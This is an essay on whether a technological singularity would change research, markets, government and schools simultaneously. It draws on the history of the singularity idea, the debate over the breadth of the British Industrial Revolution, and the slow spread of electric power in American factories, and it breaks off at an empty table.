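# Would a technological singularity transform every interconnected social system at once?

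## What the claim says and what "at once" could mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological progress feeds on itself and becomes too fast for people to predict or direct. Writers usually propose that it would happen through an intelligence explosion, in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI and each improvement speeds the next. Many also claim that because research, markets, government and schools depend on one another, a singularity would change all of them together, within a few years.

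The word "singularity" used to belong mostly to science fiction. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), and Elon Musk posted much the same on X. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, more cautiously speaks of "the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). People use the word for different events. Altman means a gradual change that has already begun. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, would look for an AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, and he has not seen one. Neither definition involves courts, schools or markets.

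### Where the idea comes from

Histories of the idea usually start from one sentence in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology "and changes in the mode of human life", which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention thinking machines. The one before it describes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, so the context is as much cultural as technical. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation, though later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words.

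I. J. Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument depends on better designers continuing to find improvements at least as fast as the remaining problems get harder. It is about machines and does not directly imply anything about institutions.

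Good had already written about institutions three years earlier. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, educating it, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical successor. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than any science ever had, and medicine would make giant strides every month. The machines could also give useful political and economic advice. They would need to, because by ending disease they would cause overpopulation and by designing efficient robots they would cause unemployment. Good attached a proviso to the advice: it would have to be sensible, and it would have to come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". That is a joke with a serious point in it. In his sketch science speeds up because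 the machine does the science, while government changes only if somebody listens. (His guess for the date was 1978.)

In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge combined von Neumann's word with Good's mechanism. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the event, whether it came from AI, computer networks, people closely coupled to computers, or biology. Without it, he thought, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the old human rules to disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, afterwards.

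Vinge based this on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works. People can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence would be a further leap of the same kind. Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies for what would happen afterward. The analogy with evolution gives a reason to expect a very large change, but it doesn't explain how a court or a school would change or how long that would take.

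The claim about society becomes explicit in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. It would alter the concepts that give life meaning, "from our business models to the cycle of human life, including death itself". A few lines earlier he writes that the approaching singularity is already transforming "every institution and aspect of human life". (Oddly, when he quotes the von Neumann sentence he cuts the phrase about changes in the mode of human life, which is the part about society.)

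Kurzweil's definition of the singularity covers the breadth, depth and speed of change, but doesn't say that everything changes at the same time. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a futurist guide to the rival definitions, adds that idea when it glosses his version as a "simultaneous disruption in all aspects of human life". Kurzweil also warns against excessive haste, because exponential growth "is not instantaneous". In the internet boom of the late 1990s, share prices ran far ahead of adoption, which rose smoothly through boom and bust. The simultaneity comes from the shape of his graph. He expects growth before the middle of this century to be so steep that it looks vertical, and a vertical line puts every change on the same date.

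As Kurzweil acknowledges, the line would never be strictly vertical, because the growth rates stay finite. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of AI beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note that only hyperbolic growth reaches infinity in a finite time. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with the quantity that is growing. Most people use "singularity" more loosely to mean very fast progress.

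### Superhuman machines and changed institutions

Two distinct claims appear together throughout this history. The first is that machines will surpass people at intellectual work, and the second is that every major social system will take a new form as a result. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, similarly separates the current version into imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world, each with its own assumptions about speed and scale.

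One can hold the first two and reject the third. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas do roughly that in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they regard economic growth above 10% a year as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. An economy growing at 4.5% a year doubles in about sixteen years, compared with under three at the 30% that some AI insiders have suggested. Moll and Imas make no prediction about 2080 or 2100, so their disagreement is with the timetable.

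This is logically possible because superiority concerns what a machine can do, while change in a school system concerns what many people and organisations have done. Inferring the second from the first requires three more premises. Somebody with the authority must put the machine to work in the system. A shortage of intelligence must be what holds the system back. The buildings, budgets, laws and habits around the machine must either adjust or stop mattering. These premises may hold for a trading desk but fail for a primary school. Some delays would also remain. A machine might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but finding out how patients fare over the next two years would still take two years.

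Vinge replied that each advance in automation brings such a great economic, military and even artistic advantage that a government which forbids it merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He also thought it impractical to confine a superhuman machine. If he is right on both counts, obstacles would not last long anywhere. But these are separate claims about competition and control, and they do not follow from the definition of superintelligence. Competition also puts more pressure on some institutions than on others, since a hedge fund that ignores a better method loses money to its rivals within months, while a probate court has no rivals.

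Society could also change a great deal without a singularity. Good allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, but thought that merely useful machines with immense memories would still almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. Genewein and colleagues describe a modern version of this idea, which they call cognitive industrialisation. If the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. Cheap intellectual work of today's quality would then affect job markets, education and politics even if the best models stopped improving.

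### Four meanings of "at once"

Economists call technologies that spread this widely general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), gave such a technology three features. Most sectors of the economy use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts complementary inventions in the sectors that adopt it, so users have to do some of the inventing themselves. Steam and electricity are the standard examples.

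Diffusion is the spread of such a technology from its first use to ordinary use across firms, households and institutions. A sudden invention can still diffuse slowly. For each social system, onset is the date when the technology begins to change it, and completion is the date when people have reorganised the system around the technology. A court where clerks draft routine orders with AI has passed its onset. It reaches completion when its procedures, staffing and deadlines are all planned around the use of AI.

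Given these dates, "at once" could mean any of four claims. Each is stronger than the one above it in the table, if it is read as including the earlier ones.

| Meaning of "at once" | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One technology changes every major system | A major system still works in the old way long after the technology became capable, cheap and legal there, or it changed for some unrelated reason |
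| Common start | The onsets fall close together | One system reorganises its work years before another gets beyond trials |
| Common pace | After onset, the systems change at similar rates | Two systems start together, and one covers in three years the ground that takes the other fifteen |
| Common finish | The completions fall close together | One system has settled into its new form while another is still partway there |

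A common finish requires the systems to start together, change at the same pace and have similar amounts of rebuilding to do. Two organisations could start together and change at the same rate but still finish years apart if one had more to change.

"Close together" is best judged relative to the length of the transition. A five-year gap between onsets hardly matters if each system takes fifty years to reorganise, but if each takes six, the first is nearly finished before the second begins. The Transpolitica guide defines the whole discontinuity as lasting a decade at most. By that definition, a ten-year gap between any two major systems would refute simultaneity.

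Common start is the easiest of the four to make trivially true. Teachers, lawyers, traders and civil servants all began trying chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so if a trial counts as a start, everything started together. A useful test has to look for changes in how an organisation does its work. The opposite mistake is to wait until the change is obvious. In Kurzweil's example, a lake owner goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of the water. The pads double every few days, and after seven doublings they cover the whole lake. A ministry that uses AI for 1% of its work might be in that position, or it might stay at 1% for a decade. Only repeated measurements can distinguish the two cases.

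Common cause has a different weakness, because no observation can refute the word "eventually". The conditions in the table are there to make the claim testable. If AI could do a system's work well, at low cost and with legal permission, and the system still carried on as before for many years, that would be evidence against the claim. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) describes a future of this kind, in which AI radically transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves others largely unaffected. He finds it a little more plausible at present than a future in which super-intelligent agents take over the economy, but says no one can tell for sure.

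Nobody can test common finish directly in 2026, because no major social system has yet fully reorganised around AI. Evidence about completion has to come from older technologies.

### Present positions

Altman expects a more gradual change than his July 2026 remark suggests. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had started but that the singularity "happens bit by bit". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear. He thought a new social contract would probably not come all at once, but that the gradual changes would look large a few decades later.

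On 13 July 2026, economists released an open letter on AI, organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed it by its release, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported nearly 2,000 signatories within days. Most of the letter appears in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They list large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities, and call on leaders to build institutions that steer AI towards complementing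 people.

The letter uses the verbs "may" and "could", so signing it committed nobody to a forecast. This helps explain how people as far apart as Paul Krugman and Niall Ferguson could both sign. The letter concerns the size and speed of change in the whole economy and does not specify which systems would change first. Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia at the AI company Anthropic, came closer to that question in a separate comment. He said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI.

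In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They also expect "asymmetric acceleration", in which technology speeds up but human thought and institutional schedules do not. So two of the best-known believers in an intelligence explosion don't expect everything to change at the same pace. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than a single step. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, doubts that there will ever be a "single magic moment" and is sure that none will come this decade.

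Others describe a transformation that takes decades or centuries. The Stanford economist Charles Jones thinks AI's eventual effects could be enormous but expects them to take decades, because weak links (tasks that nobody can skip or replace with more of another) hold back total output. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and also predicts that its effects will unfold over decades. In a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared large language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also process more knowledge than any person can grasp, and argued that the true singularity began at least two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution.

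## The British Industrial Revolution: broad change or a few industries?

The term "Industrial Revolution" usually refers to Britain's economic development between the 1760s and the 1830s, the decades of the cotton mill, the canal and James Watt's steam engine. Economic historians have disagreed for more than forty years about how much of the country it changed. Both this dispute and the one about a singularity concern whether a burst of invention changes a whole economy or only a few parts of it, leaving the rest much as before.

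The traditional account comes from David Landes and T. S. Ashton, who published a short history of the period in 1948. Ashton famously wrote that a "wave of gadgets" swept over England. In another passage, quoted in the essay *The Book of T*, he claimed that change was both broad and fast, listing innovations in agriculture, transport, manufacture, trade and finance that "surged up with a suddenness" hard to match at any other time or place. In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley recalculated Britain's growth and found it much slower than earlier statisticians had thought. They concluded that technology had advanced quickly in textiles, iron and transport, but barely in most other trades.

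### Where productivity grew

The disputed figures measure total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined and the usual measure of technical progress. Deirdre McCloskey devised the calculation, which multiplies the productivity growth of each industry with good records by its share in gross production to get its contribution to the national figure. Agriculture got a separate estimate. Subtracting all of these from the national total leaves the contribution of the rest of the economy. In *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997), the economic historian Peter Temin printed McCloskey's results beside the two revisions. The lecture slides *Recapping the Malthusian World* reproduce his table.

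| Contribution to national productivity growth, 1780–1860 (percentage points a year) | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Canals and railways | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Worsteds | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Shipping | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Iron | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Woollens | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **All modernised sectors** | **0.52** | **0.52** | **0.34** |
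| All others | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Agriculture | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| **Total** | **1.19** | **0.71** | **0.55** |

In Harley's column, cotton's productivity grew by 1.9% a year and the industry made up about 7% of production, so it contributed 0.13 percentage points to annual national productivity growth. Compounded over eighty years, that alone would raise national productivity by about 11%.

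Crafts and McCloskey disagree almost entirely about the row for "all others". Crafts kept every one of McCloskey's industry figures and changed only the national total, from 1.19% a year to 0.71%. The contribution of the remaining trades is whatever is left after subtracting the listed industries from that total, so it fell by the full amount of the cut, from 0.55 points to 0.07. Nobody had measured trades such as hat-making or soap-boiling and found them stagnant. If the revised national total were too low by a quarter of a point, the contribution of these trades would be more than four times as large as Crafts estimated.

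The usual shorthand of "cotton and iron" also fits the table badly. Iron contributed 0.02 points in all three columns. Canals, railways and shipping together contributed 0.23 points in the first two, more than cotton did.

### Temin's trade test

Direct records of inputs and outputs are missing for most of the minor trades, so Temin looked for indirect evidence in Britain's exports. He used a standard model of trade with many goods, named after David Ricardo, in which there are two countries, Britain and the rest of the world, and labour is the only cost. If a good takes *a* hours to make in Britain and *b* hours abroad, and the hourly wage is *w* in Britain and *v* abroad, Britain makes the good when *aw* is less than *bv*, which means *w/v* is less than *b/a*. When goods are ranked by *b/a*, Britain's productivity advantage, the relative wage *w/v* is the cut-off, and Britain exports all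 the goods above it and imports all those below.

If a hat takes ten hours of labor to make in Britain and twelve abroad, British hatters are 1.2 times as productive as foreign ones. If British wages are 1.1 times foreign wages, Britain exports hats. Suppose only cotton-spinning then improves enormously. Foreigners want more British cotton, mills hire more workers, and British wages rise to, say, 1.3 times foreign wages. British hats now cost more than foreign ones, so Britain starts to import them. If hatters have also improved, so that a hat takes only eight hours, they are 1.5 times as productive as foreign hatters and Britain keeps exporting hats.

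If Crafts and Harley were right, the range of British manufactured exports should have narrowed and Britain should have begun to import minor manufactures, whereas if Ashton was right, the range of exports should have stayed the same or widened.

The trade records supported Ashton's view. Cotton's share of manufactured exports rose from 18% in 1794–96 to 53% in 1834–36. The share of manufactures other than cotton, woollens and iron fell from 44% to 28% over the same period, then recovered to 36% by 1854–56. Around 1850, according to *The Book of T*, Britain exported £4.7 million of linens, £1.2 million of silks and more than £5 million of cutlery, brassware and other metal goods, along with beer, glass, soap, candles, hats, parasols and painters' colours. Imports were mostly food and raw materials, including £23.7 million of cotton and £10.7 million of sugar. The exceptions were silks, watches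 and a few cotton and woollen articles. Temin concluded that the older view was nearer the truth and that the estimates for "all others" were too low.

Harley and Crafts (2000), in *Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution*, replied with a general-equilibrium model, which solves for prices, wages and trade in all markets together. Unlike Temin's model, it includes a limited supply of farmland and more realistic consumer demand. Britain's population was growing fast, and each extra bushel grown in Britain cost more than the last, so the country had to pay for imported food. Cotton exports couldn't pay for all of it, because the price of cotton fell so far that export earnings grew much more slowly than the quantity sold. Other exports also had to grow, and they could do so without any technical progress, partly because foreign buyers did not regard their own hats or cutlery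 as perfect substitutes for British ones.

In an early version of the model, with no productivity growth in the minor export trades, those trades' simulated exports rose 2.3-fold between 1770 and 1841, compared with 2.1-fold in the records. Without diminishing returns in farming, they rose only 1.2-fold. In a variant of the model, productivity growth of 0.5% a year in these trades raised the increase to 3.4-fold, well above the actual figure, while growth of 0.2% a year again gave 2.3-fold. The trade figures therefore fit no progress in trades such as hat-making and soap-boiling about as well as they fit slow progress. Temin replied in the same issue of the journal, in *A Response to Harley and Crafts* (2000). But his original test depended on the two views leading to opposite predictions, and the list of exports can't show which view is right if a reasonable model produces wide exports from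 narrow progress.

### Breaks in individual industries

In *Localized or Generalized Growth?* (2010), Alvaro Pereira tested whether the trend in each industry's yearly output changed at some point. For every possible break year, the test measures how much better a trend that changes in that year fits the data than one that does not. It then checks whether the improvement for the best-fitting year is too large to be due to chance. Pereira ran the test separately for 1750–1800 and 1800–1850. Only cotton and iron should show a break before 1800 if growth was local, whereas most industries should if it was general.

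In the first period, nearly every series had a break. Among the industries, only coal and copper had none. Nearly all the breaks fell between 1772 and 1798. A selection shows how much the breaks differed in size.

| Industry | Break year | Growth before (% a year) | Growth after (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woollen cloth | 1773 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Paper | 1777 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Cotton yarn | 1781 | 3.1 | 7.9 |
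| Linens | 1781 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Tin | 1783 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Iron | 1790 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Building | 1792 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Sugar | 1797 | 1.4 | 8.4 |

Pereira interprets this as growth across all of industry, led by cotton and iron. Patent records support this reading, since cotton and iron accounted for only 11% of patents.

However, Pereira's series measure output, while the Crafts–Harley view is about productivity. An industry can produce more because it employs more people. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, notes that population growth sped up from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. That increase of nearly 0.8 percentage points is larger than the acceleration in paper or tin, so those two industries may have grown faster only because there were more consumers and workers. The second period is also less clear than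 the first. Growth sped up after the break in only 16 of 29 industries, and some of the new trends are very short. For example, growth in linens appears to rise from 1.9% to 9% a year, but the break comes in 1847 and the test ends in 1850.

Later estimates have moved somewhat towards the broad view without reaching it. In *Productivity Growth during the British Industrial Revolution* (2014), Crafts accepted that industrial workers' productivity had grown faster than he and others believed in the 1980s, because Britain already had more industry in the mid-eighteenth century than they had assumed. He still judged the Crafts–Harley view "basically intact". *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimated that productivity grew by 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860, whereas a modern economy can achieve 5% in a few years.

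Even inventions seem to have been less clustered in time than the phrase "wave of gadgets" suggests. Nuvolari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, graded the quality of every English patent from 1700 to 1850 and found that minor inventions clustered in time but major ones did not. This fits a history in which a few large ideas arrive irregularly and many people then spend decades improving on them.

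On this evidence, growth in British industries sped up at roughly the same time, within about a quarter of a century, but by very different amounts. Cotton yarn's growth rate rose by almost five percentage points at its break, compared with 0.3 for paper.

Steam, the most famous general-purpose technology of the age, was slower than either. Watt patented his engine in 1769, but by 1830 British industry had only about 165,000 horsepower of steam, the same as it got from water wheels. The early engines burned too much coal. A Watt engine needed about 12.5 pounds per horsepower per hour, and engineers didn't get that down to five until the middle of the nineteenth century. By Crafts's estimates, steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth before 1800, 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830, and a peak of 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870, 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

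### Dating change in research, markets, government and schools

The evidence above concerns industries, but the claim about a singularity also covers institutions. Dating when a change in an institution began and ended requires choosing a marker for each point, and a different choice can move a date by ten or twenty years, sometimes more. The order of the changes depends less on the choice of markers than the exact dates do.

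**Research.** In 1771 John Smeaton and a few colleagues founded the Society of Civil Engineers, an early sign that design was becoming a profession. The economist Walker Hanlon has found quantitative evidence that professional engineers changed how people in Britain did inventive work during the Industrial Revolution. Organised research with salaried scientists and public money came much later. A reasonable date for the completion of this change is 1916, when the government set up a Department of Scientific and Industrial Research during a war that had cut off German supplies of dyes and optical glass.

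The labour market began to change around 1780, and for some workers the first effects were good. Machines made yarn cheap, which raised demand for handloom weavers. Crafts reports 37,000 of them in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. Their weekly pay rose from 75 old pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and only 43,000 weavers remained in 1850.

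The average worker's real earnings rose slowly at first. On the wage series that Crafts prefers, they were only 11.6% above their 1770 level in 1820 and 14.3% above it in 1830, but 48.9% above it by 1850. Other historians' series show larger gains before 1840, so the length of the delay is uncertain. Crafts doesn't regard the slow early growth as a bad result, because earlier experience suggests that such rapid population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. The transformation doesn't appear to have been complete before mid-century, since textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13.4% of workers in 1851.

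**Finance.** Capital markets changed late and then very fast. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and in 1836 brokers in both cities founded stock exchanges, largely to trade railway shares. Share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845. Parliament passed more than 250 railway Acts in 1846 alone, but by 1850 the shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Investors had priced in the transformation and then priced most of it out within about seven years, while the railways themselves developed over decades. Railway capital per worker grew by 16.2% a year between 1830 and 1860, but Crafts earlier calculated that the railways added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Company law settled into its modern form with the Companies Act of 1862.

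**Government.** The Reform Act of 1832 gave seats in Parliament to industrial towns such as Manchester and Birmingham, though about four in five men in England and Wales still could not vote. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited older children's hours and, unlike earlier factory acts, provided for paid inspectors. Parliament did not extend factory regulation to most other industries until 1867, and it consolidated the law in 1878. Civil service reform followed a separate course. Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan recommended recruitment by examination in 1854, and Gladstone's government opened most departments to competition in 1870. The franchise took longest to reform. Further Acts widened it in 1867 and 1884, and Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and most women over thirty in 1918, then to women on the same terms as men in 1928.

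**Schooling.** Parliament voted its first grant for school buildings in 1833, and the Factory Act of the same year required mill children to attend some lessons. The Education Act of 1870, passed a century after Arkwright's first water-powered mill, at Cromford, set up elected boards to build schools in England and Wales wherever there were too few places. Attendance became compulsory throughout England and Wales in 1880, and most parents stopped paying fees in 1891.

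| System | Onset | Completion | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised research | 1771 | 1916 | 145 |
| Labour market | about 1780 | after 1851 | more than 70 |
| Finance | 1836 | 1862 | 26 |
| Government | 1832 | 1918 | 86 |
| Schooling | 1833 | 1891 | 58 |

The five changes began over a span of 65 years, from the engineers' society to the provincial stock exchanges. They didn't start together, since that span is longer than schooling took to complete its whole change. But three of the five began between 1832 and 1836. This cluster depends partly on which events are used to mark the starts, since Parliament had passed a weak law on mill apprentices in 1802 and canal shares had boomed in the 1790s. Even if the cluster is accepted, the changes didn't finish together, as finance completed its change 29 years before schooling and 56 years before government.

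Whether these changes had a common cause is harder to judge. The new towns and mills clearly led to the factory laws and the redrawn constituencies. But the First World War played a large part in the latest changes, those of 1916 and 1918, and campaigns for a wider franchise began before there were cotton mills. Some of these changes also prompted others. Many politicians supported the Education Act of 1870 because the Reform Act of 1867 had just given the vote to working men whom they considered ignorant.

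If the whole period from 1771 to 1918 were compressed proportionally into a single decade, the gap in onsets would be a little over four years, and finance would still finish nearly four years before government. Assuming proportional compression favours simultaneity, because if technology sped up and parliaments did not, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the gaps would be a larger part of the total.

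### Shalizi's singularity of the nineteenth century

Well before his essay with Farrell, Cosma Shalizi argued in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), that the singularity had already happened. He identified it with the Industrial Revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and said it was over by the close of 1918. He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but supported it by comparing what people expect of a singularity with the historical record. In his account, technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, and human life changed in its ecology, mentality and social organisation. Old limits of space and time gave way, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Markets and modern bureaucracies emerged as vast, inhuman systems for processing information and absorbed more and more of the world.

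He has a strong case on breadth. A Briton born in 1760 and one born in 1900 lived under different arrangements for work, travel, schooling, voting and investment, and the table of dates supports this for every system that finished changing. The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a similar point in more sober terms. He likens the Industrial Revolution to a "phase transition", after which useful knowledge became the main driver of economic change, and adds that the economy changed in many more ways than incomes. Crafts and Harley's finding that productivity gains were narrow before 1860 is compatible with this, since progress that begins in a few trades can still reach everything in 150 years.

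Shalizi's checklist does not show how fast the changes came. It lists features that were all present by 1918, and it would look the same whether they had arrived together or one by one. Measured growth was slow during much of the transformation. By the figures Crafts uses, output per worker was 64% higher in 1860 than in 1770, which is growth of about half a per cent a year. People still found the changes bewildering, but Parliament had time to pass a factory law, watch it fail and pass another. The British record cannot show whether an equally broad transformation could happen in ten years, because almost nothing in it changed that fast.

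## Electricity and computers: why the gains took decades

The delay is easier to measure in American factories than in British mills, because census-takers counted the horsepower of the American factories' motors and engines. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers probably first drove machinery with it a year later. But productivity in American manufacturing did not jump until after the First World War. The economic historian Paul David made this gap famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A dynamo is an electric generator, and David thought its history could explain why computers had so far done little for productivity.

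### From line shafts to a motor on each machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a single engine drove every machine in a steam-powered factory. Metal shafts about three inches thick hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts ran from them to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in parallel rows. The whole network turned from morning until night, however few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room. Turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

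The first electric factories replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys and another drove 500. In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. They could then shut down one department while another worked late, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. The fuel savings were only a small incentive, because fuel made up about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost. Even a 25% cut in coal use would have lowered the total cost by at most about 0.75%.

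The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. Manufacturers could arrange machines in the order the work was done. They could run cranes through the space where belts had been, put up lighter buildings and add a new wing without rehanging shafts. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, collected manufacturers' reports and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as belts.

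The benefits were public knowledge by 1901, but most factories went without them for another twenty years. Unit drive needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load. Toolmakers still built most machines for belts. Cheap power was scarce until utilities had steam turbines and long-distance lines. Factories bought the electricity for 36% of their motor capacity in 1909 and 57% in 1919.

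David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to the old factories, which still worked and which owners had to write off if they rebuilt around electricity. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that some owners may also have struggled to imagine the alternative, since it meant changing the building, the production process and how they hired and paid people. One shoe factory in Maine ran its line shafts from electric motors until 1962.

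The table combines Devine's figures with the 1889 and 1904 figures from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of mechanical power capacity in US manufacturing |
|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% |
| 1899 | just under 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

### The productivity jump of the 1920s

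Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year over the next ten years. According to Devine's indexes, manufacturing output rose by 64% between 1919 and 1929, while capital grew by only 8% and hours worked fell by 5%.

David and Wright asked whether a few industries accounted for the jump. They used the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth like yeast, which raises the whole loaf, and growth like mushrooms, which come up here and there for unrelated reasons. Growth in the 1920s looked like yeast, since productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. The exception, transport equipment, had already had an exceptional decade. Capital needed per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, and it tended to fall most where electrification had gone furthest.

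This is better evidence of a common pace than anything in the British record, because it concerns productivity and not just output. But the common pace did not extend beyond manufacturing, where total factor productivity rose by 76% over the decade, compared with 41% in mining and 14% in farming.

Changes in the labor market also contributed to the gains from electricity. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war cut off this immigration, and new laws then kept it from resuming. After 1920 the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier, and employers became choosier about whom they hired and kept workers longer. David and Wright regard this as a largely independent development that happened to come at the right time for electrification.

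Britain electrified its factories later than the United States, but faster. Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Capital used per unit of output fell in every branch of manufacturing, as expected with electrification. But TFP in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, a smaller gain than in America. David and Wright suspect that American managers' long experience of high wages and the supply of high-school graduates explain part of the difference, though an overvalued pound and lost export markets also hurt British industry. This rough comparison suggests that countries and firms that adopt AI late can copy a finished design and skip decades of trial and error, but that copying the technology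 won't bring the whole gain.

### Laboratories, utilities and high schools

General Electric opened its research laboratory in 1900, and DuPont, Kodak and AT&T built up their own over the next 25 years. American industrial laboratories employed fewer than 3,000 scientists and engineers in 1921 and about 28,000 in 1940. General Electric had a lamp business to protect, so electricity clearly prompted its laboratory. Electricity explains much less about the laboratories at DuPont and Kodak, which were chemical businesses, and German dye-makers had employed research chemists since the 1870s.

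**Regulation.** Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electric utilities in 1907, and most other states followed. Congress added federal control of holding companies and interstate power sales in 1935, after the collapse of Samuel Insull's utility empire. Electrification led to these laws, but its spread also depended on political change. According to David and Wright, political changes that freed utilities from town governments helped them attract capital and build regional networks. The real price of electricity then fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917, and the last phase of factory electrification began.

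**Schooling.** About 9% of American 18-year-olds were high-school graduates in 1910, and about half were in 1940, a rise that the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz call the high school movement. Factory electrification does not explain this well. Farm states such as Iowa, Kansas and Nebraska were among the leaders, while industrial districts lagged because teenagers there could leave school for a factory wage. More of them stayed in school when the Depression eliminated those jobs. Growing demand for office workers also made a diploma worth having.

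Schools influenced factories more than the reverse. David and Wright doubt that high schools taught the particular skills that electrified plants needed. Employers wanted people who could read, count, learn one routine after another and turn up reliably, and a diploma was a convenient sign of these qualities.

| System | Onset | Completion | Years between | Role of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
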